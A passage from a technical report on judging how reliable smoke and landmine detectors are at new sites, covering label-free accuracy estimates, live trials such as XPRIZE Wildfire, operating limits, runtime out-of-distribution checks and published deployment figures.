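The predictions also helped to set the alarm threshold. Averaged over all the conditions, F1 was 64.1% with a threshold chosen on undamaged images, 66.0% when the monitor chose one for each image, and 66.2% with the best fixed threshold for each condition. The gain came entirely from lower thresholds, which raised recall from 51% to 57% but also raised false positives from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. In fog, the monitor set the threshold slightly too low and F1 fell by 0.4 points. A fire agency might prefer to limit false positives instead. When Becker and colleagues set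 a limit of 0.1 per image and used the monitor's raw predictions to meet it, the detector exceeded the limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. Adjusting the predictions with labelled validation images kept the small detector within the limit, but did not always do so for two larger ones.

The same team also tested the monitor under natural conditions, using driving scenes from city streets, highways and residential areas by day and night. For vehicles, its error was 0.031, compared with 0.068 for the baseline. A monitor that used only image brightness achieved about 85% of that improvement, with an error of 0.037. For people in city streets at night, the baseline was more accurate than the monitor. The training and test scenes all came from one dataset, BDD100K, so the experiment did not test how the monitor performs in a different region or with a different camera.

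### Radar at sea

Radar researchers have the same problem, because waves reflect radar signals and the pattern changes with the weather. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 recordings made on the coast at Yantai, China, over three days in November 2022. The targets were ships, buoys and a simulated object. The team trained eight detectors on one recording each and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points, with equal weight given to low and high true error rates.

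| Method | Target or no target | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods did worst on the recordings where the detectors made the most errors, because the detectors stayed confident in their wrong answers. Optimal transport, the team's own method, also uses how common each class was in training. It pairs the detector's outputs with a set of labels in those proportions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. If 20% of the training examples contained a target and 20% of the new ones still do, but the detector reports targets in only 5% of the new ones, at least 15% of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is.

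These results on measured data are impressive, but they depend on class proportions staying the same. That assumption was reasonable for radar recordings from one stretch of coast over three days. It would fail for the mine images, because about 27% of the familiar Italian test images contain a mine, compared with 81% of the American ones. A perfect classifier would detect mines in 81% of the American images, and comparing that with the Italian proportion would give an estimated error rate of 54%, when the true rate would be zero.

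### Why unlabelled images cannot identify accuracy by themselves

The methods differ in what they assume about the two sites, and Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid making such an assumption. In a simplified version of their example, a smoke classifier raises an alarm whenever a frame contains a pale patch. At the old site, half the test frames contain smoke. Pale patches appear in 90% of the frames with smoke and 30% of those without, so the classifier is right on 80% of the test frames. At the new site, pale patches appear in 36% of frames, and nobody knows which frames contain smoke.

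| What might be true at the new site | Frames with smoke | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frame with or without a pale patch contains smoke as often as before | 35% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Frames with and without smoke show pale patches as often as before | 10% | 72% | 90% | 25% |
| Every pale patch is dust and there is no smoke | 0% | 64% | Undefined | 0% |

The first row is covariate shift in its formal sense, the second is label shift, and the third is concept shift. All three would produce the same unlabelled frames and the same alarms, so a method that gives the right answer under covariate shift must give the wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. More data does not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the labelled old-site images and of how often each kind of image occurs at the new site.

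The general proof builds on the intuition that a method able to estimate every classifier's accuracy could also label the images. Two classifiers might give the same answers except on foggy frames, where one always answers "smoke" and the other "no smoke". A method that correctly identified the more accurate one at the new site would reveal whether most foggy frames there contained smoke. Repeating this for every kind of image would give the best answer for each. Estimating accuracy for any possible classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier, and unlabelled images alone do not contain enough information to do either.

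If a team assumes covariate shift, it can estimate performance at the new site simply by reweighting its old-site results to match the new site. Suppose haze appears in 10% of old frames and 40% of new ones, and the classifier's error rate is 30% in haze and 5% in clear air. Its error rate was 7.5% at the old site and should be 15% at the new one. But this method requires old-site examples of everything that appears at the new site. If the American ground includes a kind of gravel that never occurs in the Italian images, the team has no results to reweight for it.

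Local knowledge can sometimes support an assumption. For example, a fire agency may know roughly how many fires a valley has each year, which narrows the range of possible label shift. The agency would still have to find out whether the pale patches in the images were smoke or dust.

### Hazards missed in every copy

Consistency has a similar blind spot. Manoharan and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one object, where a detector finds it in each altered copy with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that two copies give the same result is

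p² + (1 − p)²

The consistency score is 0.82 whether p, the detector's chance of finding the object, is 0.9 or 0.1. A detector that misses the object every time is perfectly consistent. The proof that a better detector scores higher therefore applies only when p is above one half.

Their actual score gives 0 to any pair of copies without matching boxes, to avoid rewarding constant misses. That suits street scenes in which most images contain a car. On a fire camera, however, a frame with no smoke and no boxes also scores 0, the same as a frame with a missed fire. And if an image contains two mines, and the detector finds one in every copy but misses the other in every copy, the score depends only on the mine it found.

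Comparing different models does not solve this. Zang and colleagues point out that models with the same training data and design tend to make the same mistakes, which measures of disagreement cannot detect. When a mine is at thermal crossover or under leaves, every model may classify the ground as empty with high confidence.

### Trends that break or reverse

Straight-line trends also have known exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used for detecting breast cancer. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The images differed between hospitals largely because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, much as two camera networks might differ in lenses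 and image processing.

They also found weaker trends after adding some kinds of synthetic damage, especially Gaussian noise, and in a version of the camera-trap data that split the familiar images differently. The type of damage mattered, since the trend had been almost perfectly linear with synthetic fog on the same photographs.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the trend can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar images do worse on new ones. Wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. This may happen when a model fits the wrong labels by relying on details unrelated to the hazard. If those details vary little at the old site, they do little harm there, but they can all change at once at a new site. The missing and misplaced boxes in the original mine dataset and the shortcuts described earlier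 suggest that outdoor hazard data can contain both wrong labels and irrelevant features.

The change in ranking among Hamdan and colleagues' eight wildfire classifiers is weaker evidence against such trends, because the classifiers' accuracies on the familiar dataset all lie within 3 points of one another. A trend that is clear across models ranging from poor to excellent can disappear among a few good ones, which are usually what a team choosing a detector has to compare.

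### Ranking detectors and flagging bad sites

Supporters of label-free estimates can reply that many decisions do not need an exact error rate. A team only needs to know which of two detectors is better at the new site to choose between them, and which of twenty valleys look most difficult to plan its field trials. Estimates that are always 10 points too high would still rank the detectors and valleys correctly.

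This is a good argument when the errors are similar across the options, but they are not always similar. If one detector is overconfident on dust and another is not, average thresholded confidence will favour the overconfident one. When the consensus score was used to compare a briefly trained model with a fully trained one, it ranked the wrong detector higher in more than a quarter of the scenes. In the radar tests, the confidence-based methods were least accurate on the recordings with the highest error rates, which are the ones a warning system most needs to identify.

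If far fewer frames than usual score above the threshold, or the boxes become unstable, a team therefore has good reason to inspect the images or hold a trial at the new site first. The warning may be false, but checking it takes only time. A reassuring estimate is weaker evidence, because a detector that makes confident mistakes or consistently misses hazards also produces one.

The tests described here used animals, street scenes, people, ships and standard photograph collections, but not wildfire smoke or landmines. A team can check how far to trust an estimator by testing it on sites whose images are already labelled. For the mine detectors, that would mean setting the threshold on Italian validation images, estimating performance on the American images without using their labels, and comparing the estimate with the labelled result. The comparison would need several held-out sites, since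 an estimator could come close at one by luck.

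## The case for live field trials

Most of the tests described so far score a model on saved images. Supporters of live field trials argue that only an outdoor test of the whole system counts, because a fire agency or a mine-clearance team needs hazards found and reported in time. A detector that recognises every smoke plume in its test images is no use if the camera is pointing elsewhere or the alert never arrives.

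### Failures outside the image

An autonomous firefighting system has to notice a possible fire, send the data, work out the location, fly a drone there, confirm the fire and drop water or retardant on it. Suppose each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole system then succeeds 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. Making the first step perfect would raise this only to 77%.

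The steps also share one time limit. A square of 1,000 square kilometres is about 32 kilometres on each side, so a drone flying at 25 metres per second from the centre needs almost 15 minutes to reach a corner. A headwind of 10 metres per second would raise that to about 25 minutes. Even if the detector detected the smoke instantly, the system would miss a ten-minute limit.

Other failures appear only when components work together, so testing each sensor on its own images would miss them. A tower camera might report smoke while a drone reports heat a kilometre upwind. Both reports could come from the same fire, since smoke drifts, but software that treats them as two separate fires may wait for a second sensor to confirm each one. Software that merges reports too readily may instead combine the smoke of a wildfire with the heat of a nearby campfire and send the drone to the campfire.

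A live trial can also expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as condensation on a lens.

### Parts of a good trial

Testers should hide the location and timing of the hazards. A team that knows a fire will start in the north at ten o'clock can aim its cameras there and lower its alarm threshold for a few minutes. Irregular gaps between fires, some of them long, make this harder.

Without decoys, a system that responded to every heat source could still score perfectly. The decoys need to match the target in every way except the one being tested. If people stand beside the decoy campfires but not beside the target fire, a detector could pass the test by avoiding people.

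The team should freeze its software and thresholds before the first hazard appears. Suppose a detector gives the first fire a score of 0.6 and misses it because the threshold is 0.8. If the team then lowers the threshold to 0.5 and finds the second fire, the false alarm count from the first half of the trial doesn't apply to the version that found it. Such changes are sensible during development, but each new version needs its own trial.

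Someone other than the developers should record where and when each hazard appeared and decide which alarms match a hazard. A match should require the right place as well as the right time. If a system raises six false alarms at random moments in an eight-hour trial, there is about a 12% chance that at least one falls in the ten minutes after any given ignition. XPRIZE appointed an independent judging panel and issued written rules for each round of its competition.

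Testers also need to set the pass criterion in advance, including when the clock starts. XPRIZE has described its time limit in several ways. At the 2023 launch, it asked teams to suppress a fire within 10 minutes of detection. An early XPRIZE design proposal started the clock when the fire began to move or reached 2 metres across. The awards announcement (XPRIZE, 2026) gave the limit as 10 minutes from ignition. Under the launch wording, a system that took an hour to detect a fire could still pass, whereas a limit measured from ignition includes the minutes that smoke needs to rise above the trees.

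Testers need a record of the wind, temperature, humidity, light and distance, along with every image and message the system produced. If the system misses a fire, they can then trace how far the signal got through it.

| Last trace of the fire in the record | Where to look for the failure |
|---|---|
| No trace in any image or sensor reading | Camera positions, terrain or choice of sensor |
| Visible in an image, but no box | The vision model |
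| A box with a score below the threshold | The vision model or the threshold |
| An alarm from one sensor, but no alert from the system | The data link or the software that combines reports |
| A correct alert after the time limit | Delays in any earlier step |
| A correct alert, but the drone flew to the wrong place | The location estimate or navigation |

### Trials of demining equipment

Mine-clearance organisations have long run trials like these, mostly to test metal detectors. In 2003, the European standards body CEN published an agreed procedure for such tests, CWA 14747. Some of its tests measure how far away a detector responds to a piece of metal in air or in a particular soil. A blind test is closer to real use. Testers bury targets in marked lanes, and operators who don't know the positions search the lanes and mark wherever they think a target lies. Results depend on the operator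 as well as the equipment, so several people usually search the same lanes.

Freshly dug soil can reveal where test hazards are buried, so testers need to let the ground settle before the trial. This is especially important for vision models, which can learn to detect disturbed soil instead of the hazards themselves.

To score a blind test, testers draw a circle, called a halo, around each target and count any mark inside it as a detection. Some marks will land there by luck. If false marks are scattered at random, with an average of λ per square metre, the chance that at least one falls inside a halo of radius r is

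1 − e^(−λπr²)

If a detector places two false marks per square metre at random, the chance that at least one falls within 15 centimetres of a given hazard is 13%, and the chance that one falls within 50 centimetres is 79%. A useless detector can therefore achieve high recall if testers count any mark within a large radius of a hazard as a detection. Recall means little unless they also report that radius and the false alarm rate.

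Few researchers who work on drone-based detection have access to a realistic test site. Baur's *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* describes a new one in Pawnee, Oklahoma, on a range run by Oklahoma State University. It is a seeded field, where researchers placed 143 known items of explosive ordnance of many types.

Baur used the field to compare 34 datasets. Some came from drones carrying colour, thermal, multispectral and hyperspectral cameras, laser scanners, radar and magnetometers. Others came from ground instruments, such as handheld metal detectors and cart-mounted sensors. Drone-mounted colour cameras were the most accurate for items on the surface and the most cost-effective. Traditional handheld metal detectors worked best for buried items.

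Comparing the methods by recall alone is misleading because they provide different kinds of information. A magnetometer may register metal without distinguishing a mine from a horseshoe, while a sharp photograph may show the exact type of mine. Baur's AIU Index therefore distinguishes three levels of detection (an anomaly, an identifiable anomaly and a unique identifiable anomaly) and accounts for the false positive rate at each level. A method that finds every mine, but only as an anomaly, could leave a clearance team with hundreds of harmless objects to dig up.

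Using one field also means that differences between minefields cannot explain the ranking, although weather and soil moisture can still change between surveys. But a permanent field stops being a blind test once developers have trained on images of it or learned where the items lie. Testers can delay this by moving some of the items and keeping the new positions secret.

### The XPRIZE semifinals

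The autonomous track of XPRIZE Wildfire tested complete systems on live fires. According to Mouallem, 29 teams qualified and 15 reached the semifinals, where XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the field.

Team Crossfire, from the University of Maryland, demonstrated its system on burning wooden pallets in October 2025. The university's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* (2026) describes how it worked. A commercial drone filmed the test area with visible-light and thermal cameras. A deep learning model, which students had trained on 40,000 images to identify high-risk and decoy fires, searched the footage for flames, and the thermal data had to confirm that the fire was active. The software then added a dot to a map, and the judges followed each step live on a monitor.

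Requiring both kinds of evidence reduces false alarms but lowers recall. Suppose the thermal check and the vision model each find 90% of fires and each respond to 5% of harmless scenes, independently of each other. Together they respond to 0.25% of harmless scenes but find only 81% of fires. The rule also does little to prevent false alarms from campfires, which are hot and have real flames. To reject a campfire, the vision model has to recognise what kind of fire it is.

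The University of Maryland's *Terps Look to the Sky to Solve a Burning Challenge* reports that the system located the fires to within a metre, using a laser rangefinder linked to GPS. From 200 metres away, an error of only 0.3 degrees in the laser's direction would shift the estimated position by a metre.

In the suppression part, a larger drone hovered about 14 metres above a separate, identical pallet fire and dropped a water payload that put it out. A second drone watched from higher up and helped the operator position the first. The team did not reach the finals. The university gives neither a false alarm rate nor a reason for the elimination, so the result is not evidence that the vision model failed.

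### The finals at Nenana

XPRIZE held the finals over two weeks in June 2026 near Nenana, Alaska. Each team had to monitor an area of 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours and find and suppress up to three small controlled fires without human intervention, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). Teams had 10 minutes for each fire. Volunteers from the University of Alaska lit a decoy barbecue or campfire and stood by to put out any fire the machines missed, Mouallem reports. Fire protection engineers think even 10 minutes may be too slow in some winds, according to the University of Maryland.

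XPRIZE chose the site because it is large and sparsely populated, and because a University of Alaska team experienced in drone testing could manage the airspace. XPRIZE said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it would let the competing teams install equipment in the test area beforehand, and they began arriving and surveying the site earlier in June. The finals therefore tested systems whose teams had time to prepare for the site, unlike a drone crew sent to a sudden emergency.

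XPRIZE named five finalists in January, but several teams withdrew or were delayed before their tests. FireSwarm Solutions withdrew to concentrate on selling its product, and Data Blanket also dropped out. AURA Foresight, a merger of two semifinalist teams from Britain and Australia, took an open place only weeks before the tests. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between high school students and drone companies, had to improvise a new way to drop water after the US aviation regulator did not approve its original capsule. It withdrew hours before its test, and XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why. Dryad Networks had to postpone because equipment arrived late. These problems support the case for live trials because a test on images would not reveal them, but they also meant that only two of the original five finalists took the test.

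Because the area was so large, all three remaining teams used ground sensors to watch continuously and sent out aircraft to extend the search or check alerts. From 100 metres up, the thermal camera in Gallagher and colleagues' mine study would cover a strip about 84 metres wide. A drone carrying it at 20 metres per second would search about one square kilometre in ten minutes, so covering the whole area in that time would take about 1,000 drones.

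Anduril's system began with mid-wave infrared cameras on a tower, which have the advantage for small fires described earlier. Aircraft with other infrared and optical sensors covered ground that hills or trees hid from the tower. The company's software, Lattice Fire, compared and combined the reports from all these sensors. Once it confirmed a fire, it sent the nearest Ghost-X drone, which checked the position with its own mid-wave camera and dropped balls of fire retardant. Using several sensors gave Anduril several chances to detect each fire, but the system depended on matching reports from different angles and times.

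AURA Foresight mounted ordinary cameras on boom lifts to watch for smoke. Its software estimated the fire's location by ray casting, which follows a camera's line of sight to where it meets the ground on a digital elevation map. This is imprecise at long range. From a camera 20 metres above flat ground, a fire 5 kilometres away appears only 0.23 degrees below the horizontal, and an error of 0.05 degrees would put it 1.4 kilometres too far away. AURA therefore refined the estimate by triangulating from more than one camera. The same error measured horizontally moves the line of sight by only about 4 metres at that distance, but the cameras may both be pointing at smoke that has drifted from the fire. A small drone with thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder then flew out to distinguish the fire from decoys, and larger drones carried the water.

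Dryad's first alerts came from 170 solar-powered sensors that detect the gases a smouldering fire gives off before there is much smoke or flame to see. After an alert, an observation drone located the fire and checked it with infrared and optical cameras, and a second drone dropped the suppressant. Dryad's time to first detection therefore doesn't show how well a vision model finds fires. A barbecue also gives off combustion gases, so the system may have relied largely on the cameras to reject decoys.

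Gas sensors also depend on wind and distance. If Dryad had spread its 170 sensors evenly over the whole area, they would have been about 2.4 kilometres apart, and a fire would have started on average about 900 metres from the nearest one. A wind of 3 metres per second would take five minutes to carry the gas that far, and the gas would reach that sensor only if the wind blew towards it. A different layout would change these figures, but the travel time would still count towards the limit.

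### Results from Nenana

No team won the $3.5 million grand prize. XPRIZE instead divided $2.5 million among the three teams and gave Anduril a separate $1 million bonus for detection.

| Team | What XPRIZE recognised | What other accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Software linking detection to suppression ($1.2 million); rapid and precise detection with several sensors ($1 million bonus) | Missed its first two fires and chose to attempt a third, according to Mouallem |
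| Dryad Networks | A complete autonomous system of gas sensors and drones ($800,000) | Detected and verified the target fire in 12 minutes or less, according to the company |
| AURA Foresight | Autonomous detection within the ten-minute limit ($500,000) | No separate account of its detection times |

Anduril's trial took place on June 19. Mouallem, who was at the finals, reports that less than two hours remained by the time the judges conferred about the two misses. They let the company choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its suppression drones, and trying once more, and it chose to try again. XPRIZE's awards announcement does not include a result for that third attempt or for any other individual fire.

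There is also no published cause for the two misses. Mouallem says Anduril struggled to make its machines agree about what they were seeing. This suggests a problem in combining the sensors' reports, but the disagreement could also have come from a poor view, a location error or a mistake by one vision model. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the vision model alone was at fault.

The bonus is hard to reconcile with two missed fires. According to XPRIZE's *Finalist Teams Book* (2026), it was for teams that "successfully demonstrate accurate, precise, and rapid detection". Anduril may have detected the third fire quickly, or the judges may have given credit for precise locations and few false alarms. Without the scores, an agency cannot infer the system's recall from the bonus.

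Dryad Networks (2026) also claims that its system ignored any decoy fires and that its drone hit the target with suppressant. These are the company's own statements, and hitting a fire with suppressant does not necessarily put it out. The 12-minute figure is an upper limit, so detection may have taken less than 10 minutes, but the figure does not establish that. If the clock started at ignition, a fire that took 12 minutes to verify would already have exceeded the time limit for the entire task.

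XPRIZE's recognition of AURA is more specific. XPRIZE credits the team with detecting the fire within a ten-minute limit, but not with putting it out in that time. The University of Sheffield, one of AURA's partners, calls computer vision key to rapid detection systems but gives no results from the trial.

Neither XPRIZE's log of the finals nor its awards announcement contains detection times for each fire, false alarm counts, weather during each test or a judges' report. Even with those details, an agency could not establish a recall rate from at most three fires per team, and it would still have to ask how closely the controlled fires resembled real ones. But the detection times and sensor records would help developers identify what went wrong, which matters more to them than the ranking.

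Saved camera frames would also make a live trial useful after it ended. If the frames show smoke that the model missed, developers can run the footage through each new version without lighting another fire. If the smoke never entered a frame, they need to move a camera or add one. Image tests cannot replace live trials, but the two work best together, because a team can light only a few fires in a day and can replay the footage as often as it likes.

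## The case for limited operating conditions, human confirmation and monitoring

Many safety engineers think that no test before deployment, whether on saved images or live fires, can establish how reliable a detector is. Weather, vegetation and cameras keep changing after the test ends, and some failures are so rare that they appear only after millions of images. These engineers would approve a detector only for conditions where there is evidence that it works, have people check its alarms, and keep measuring its performance in use.

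Limiting a detector's operating conditions reduces what the evidence has to establish. A claim that a detector finds smoke "in California" covers fog, snow, night and hurricane-force wind. A claim about clear daylight within 15 kilometres of named cameras covers far less, so a team can test it more thoroughly. An error also does less harm when there are other ways to find fires. If people still phone in fires and aircraft still patrol, a missed fire delays the response by the minutes that the detector could have saved. The delay would be much longer for an agency that had closed its lookout towers.

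### Stating the conditions and tying evidence to each

The first step is to write down the operating conditions, with limits that an operator can check during use. Requiring that a ridge 15 kilometres away be visible leaves less room for argument than requiring "good visibility". The table gives an example for a drone that uses a thermal camera to search for mines on the surface.

| Condition | Example limit | Evidence needed | Check during use |
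|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 4 to 6 metres | Recall at several heights over inert mines | Laser rangefinder |
| Vegetation | Less than 20% cover | Recall on plots with different amounts of cover | Share of each image covered by plants |
| Soil and time of day | Dry soil, away from thermal crossover | Flights over inert mines through a full day | Soil probe and an inert mine placed in view |
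| Type of mine | Types in the test set | Separate recall for each type | Records of the mines laid in the area |

If the team has no evidence for a row, it has to run another test or narrow the limit. It also needs evidence for combinations of conditions that interact, such as soil moisture and time of day.

Every limit also reduces how often the team can use the detector. If five independent conditions each hold 80% of the time, all five hold together only 33% of the time.

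### Silent running, stages and withdrawal

Next, the team runs the detector on live images and stores its alarms without showing them to dispatchers, who work as before. After a fire season, the team compares the stored alarms with every fire that callers, aircraft or lookouts reported within view of the cameras. The team should also store scores too low to trigger an alarm, so that it can work out how well the detector would have worked with a different threshold.

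Silent running measures recall better for mines than for smoke. A drone can photograph a field before a clearance team searches it by hand, and the team's finds then reveal most of the mines the detector missed. Smoke detectors lack a similar check because nobody searches a whole mountain range for small fires.

If the results are good enough, the team can show the alarms to a few operators, then to more. California expanded its use of smoke detection this way. Testing began at six command centres in early 2023, according to USC Story Space's *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection*, and expanded to all 21 in September, according to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*. ALERTCalifornia limited access to authorised and trained users. A staged rollout protects people only if the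 team decides beforehand which results would stop it from moving to the next stage.

The team should set triggers for withdrawal at the same time, because agreeing on them is harder after a failure. One trigger might be a fire that was plainly visible in stored frames for ten minutes without an alarm. Another might be more false alarms in a week than the operators agreed to handle. Cameras that get a new lens or a new version of the model should also return to silent running. The team can withdraw only the affected cameras, such as one on a foggy coast, and keep the rest of the network running.

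### What the safety standards ask for

Engineers have written most of these steps into standards for vehicles and aircraft.

| Document | Version | Main requests | Relevance to fire and mine detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* | 2022 | Find situations in which a system causes harm without any fault, reduce them, and keep looking for new ones in use | Covers road vehicles; the method carries over |
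| ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* | 2024 | Set safety requirements for the AI components, control the training and test data, and monitor after release | Covers road vehicles; the advice on data carries over |
| UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* | Third edition, 2023 | Write a safety case, with indicators that reveal in service whether its claims still hold | Mainly covers vehicles that operate without human supervision; closer to an autonomous firefighting drone than to a camera whose alarms people confirm |
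| Machine-learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator | Concept paper, Issue 2, 2024; proposed specifications, 2025 | Define the operating conditions, demonstrate that the data cover them, and monitor inputs and outputs in use | Could cover software that helps to fly a drone; hardly affects a camera that only looks for mines |

ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to this report because it covers failures in which no part is broken, as when a smoke detector mistakes fog for smoke. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Testing and use should reveal unknown hazardous situations, so that developers can fix the system or exclude those situations from its operating conditions.

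UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a written argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. It does not set a minimum recall, and neither do the other three, so a fire agency that wanted one would have to choose the figure and write it into a contract. Mine-clearance organisations also have the International Mine Action Standards, which cover equipment testing and land clearance but were not written specifically for trained vision models.

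### Flagging unfamiliar images during use

Written limits cannot cover every unfamiliar scene, so some systems add a runtime check that flags input unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution input, while the detector is running. The check evaluates one image or bounding box at a time, unlike label-free estimates, which describe a whole site.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, built a check that needs no further training. It takes the detector's internal features inside a box, a list of numbers z, and measures how far they lie from the average features μ of each known class:

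distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how the features of familiar objects normally vary, so a departure counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class, with a small correction for the area of the box. The check then ranks this score against n familiar boxes of similar size:

u = (1 + number of familiar boxes with an equal or lower score) / (n + 1)

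If 9 of 999 familiar boxes score as low as the new box or lower, u is 0.01, and a check with a threshold of 0.05 flags the new box. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96, but u was only 0.002.

Comparing each box only with others of similar size spreads false flags much more evenly. When Lee and colleagues ranked all boxes together at a 5% threshold, the share of familiar objects flagged ranged from almost none to 37%, depending on the size of the box and whether the edge of the image cut it off. When they ranked the groups separately, the share ranged from about 1% to 8%.

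The check still lets many unknown objects through. With the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar objects, 14% to 44% of unknown ones passed, depending on the datasets, compared with 72% to 81% when using confidence scores alone. On one of the two training datasets, the check was weakest for the smallest boxes, less than about 112 pixels wide. Distant smoke usually falls in that group.

The limit on false flags also holds only if familiar objects look the same in use as they did in the reference set. If unfamiliar gravel changes the features of every box, the check may flag correctly detected mines as well as stones. This is a useful warning on the first day at a new site, but the team can't work with a check that flags every box.

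### When a check ignores labels

Some runtime checks learn only from unlabelled images, by solving a substitute task such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that these checks can fail completely. Training encourages a check to keep the information that helps with the substitute task and discard the rest. If the discarded information is what separates known classes from new ones, the check cannot recognise a new class, whatever threshold it uses.

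Suppose a check learns to use shadows and grass to recognise how photographs of mines have been rotated. It may retain no information about the shape of the casing, so it would not flag a new type of mine on familiar grass as unusual.

Yang and colleagues withheld a quarter of the classes in three datasets (facial expressions, car models and dishes of food) and tested whether various checks could recognise the withheld classes as new. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is rated more likely to be new than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Checks trained without labels scored between 46% and 64%. A simple check based on the confidence of a classifier trained with labels scored 69% to 79%, which is still weak. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar ones.

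The new classes in these experiments closely resemble old ones, so the results don't mean that such a check would miss snow on a site whose training images were all taken in summer. Yang and colleagues found that a label-free method worked well when the unfamiliar images were very different. A team could reasonably use such a check to notice a change of season, but not a new type of mine.

### Objects that never get a box

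Checks like Lee and colleagues' can only judge boxes that the detector has drawn, so they also miss any obstacle it doesn't box. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested detectors on 557 unfamiliar obstacles in road scenes. A detector trained only on known classes found 142 of them. A detector trained with VOS, a method for scoring its own boxes as known or unknown, found 16.

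Ilyas and colleagues instead pasted generated objects into street scenes and trained the detector to box them as "unknown". This version found 474 of the 557 obstacles, but it also drew 471 false boxes. Developers could try the same with unfamiliar mines lying on the surface, though it would not help with mines hidden under leaves.

### CICLOPE and its false alarms

CICLOPE is a Portuguese network of camera towers with a long operating record. Its operator, the research institute INOV, says the network has more than 150 towers, covers over 45% of the country, and confirms and locates fires within 5 minutes of ignition (Rodrigues, 2024, *Remote monitoring and decision support from INOV*). INOV also says on its *CICLOPE* page that detection works even in adverse conditions such as fog.

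*Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning* (Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira, 2024) reports that CICLOPE's detector used fixed rules instead of a trained model, and looked for sudden changes in brightness. It found most real fires but raised so many false alarms that they hid the real ones and reduced control-room operators' trust in the system. Of the 3,949 false-alarm images the researchers collected, 82% were of clouds or fog. False alarms were most common between 8:00 and 10:00, and real alarms between 11:00 and 17:00.

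The researchers proposed a second model to re-check each alarm. On about 900 test images, it was 99.7% accurate, and 0.2% of the alarms it accepted were false. That means it accepted about one of roughly 400 false alarms and rejected about two of roughly 500 real ones. If it did as well on a day with 34 real alarms and 3,400 false ones, operators would see about 9 of the false ones.

There is reason to doubt that it would do as well. The second model receives a crop around each alarm. People drew the boxes for 89% of the real alarms, while CICLOPE's software drew them for all the false ones. The researchers enlarged the two kinds of box by different amounts. If the boxes were square, the crops would average about 220 pixels across for the hand-drawn boxes and 340 for the others. The model could therefore have learned to tell real alarms from false ones by the scale of the crop. Gonçalves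 and colleagues planned field tests, which would remove that clue.

INOV researchers have also trained a detector to search whole images, using pictures from ten towers in the Leiria region (Fernandes, Utkin and Chaves, 2024, *Enhanced Automatic Wildfire Detection System Using Big Data and EfficientNets*). On 17,023 test images, the model found 89.2% of those with smoke and raised false alarms on 0.306% of those without. A rotating camera there produces an image about every four seconds, so this rate would mean about 66 raw false alarms per camera per day. The test images came from the same ten towers as the training images, so the rate could be higher elsewhere.

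Fernandes and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the missed plumes and found none. The model missed large and small plumes, against ground and sky, in varied light. This is a problem for limiting operating conditions, because a team can only exclude conditions it can identify. Setting a minimum plume size or a range of operating hours would not have prevented these misses.

### California's published figures

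ALERTCalifornia had about 1,240 cameras in May 2026, according to *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026). The latest published results are the Cal Fire official's 2025 figures, given earlier, of 3,600 fires, more than half of them flagged before any emergency call. Axis Communications, which supplies the cameras, includes these figures in its press release *Statewide Camera Network and AI Advance Early Wildfire Detection Across California*, but also makes the weaker claim that the network "supported response efforts" for about 3,600 incidents. That could include fires that callers reported first and staff then watched on camera. The release gives no count of false alarms or missed fires.

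In 2023, Cal Fire put the share of fires detected before an emergency call at 40%, so the system may have improved. More cameras in remote places would also raise this share, even if the detector stayed the same. The share is also a poor measure of recall. If a detector finds 100 fires, 51 of them before an emergency call, the share is 51% whether it missed 10 other fires or 300.

Cal Fire's own measure of success also can't show how often the system fails. Its deputy chief for fire intelligence told Government Technology that the agency counts the fires it puts out "that you never hear about". Putting out those fires is a real benefit, but the count leaves out the system's failures.

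### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Road vehicles are a clearer example of evidence found after release. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a system that steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA had found four crashes in which a car using the system entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

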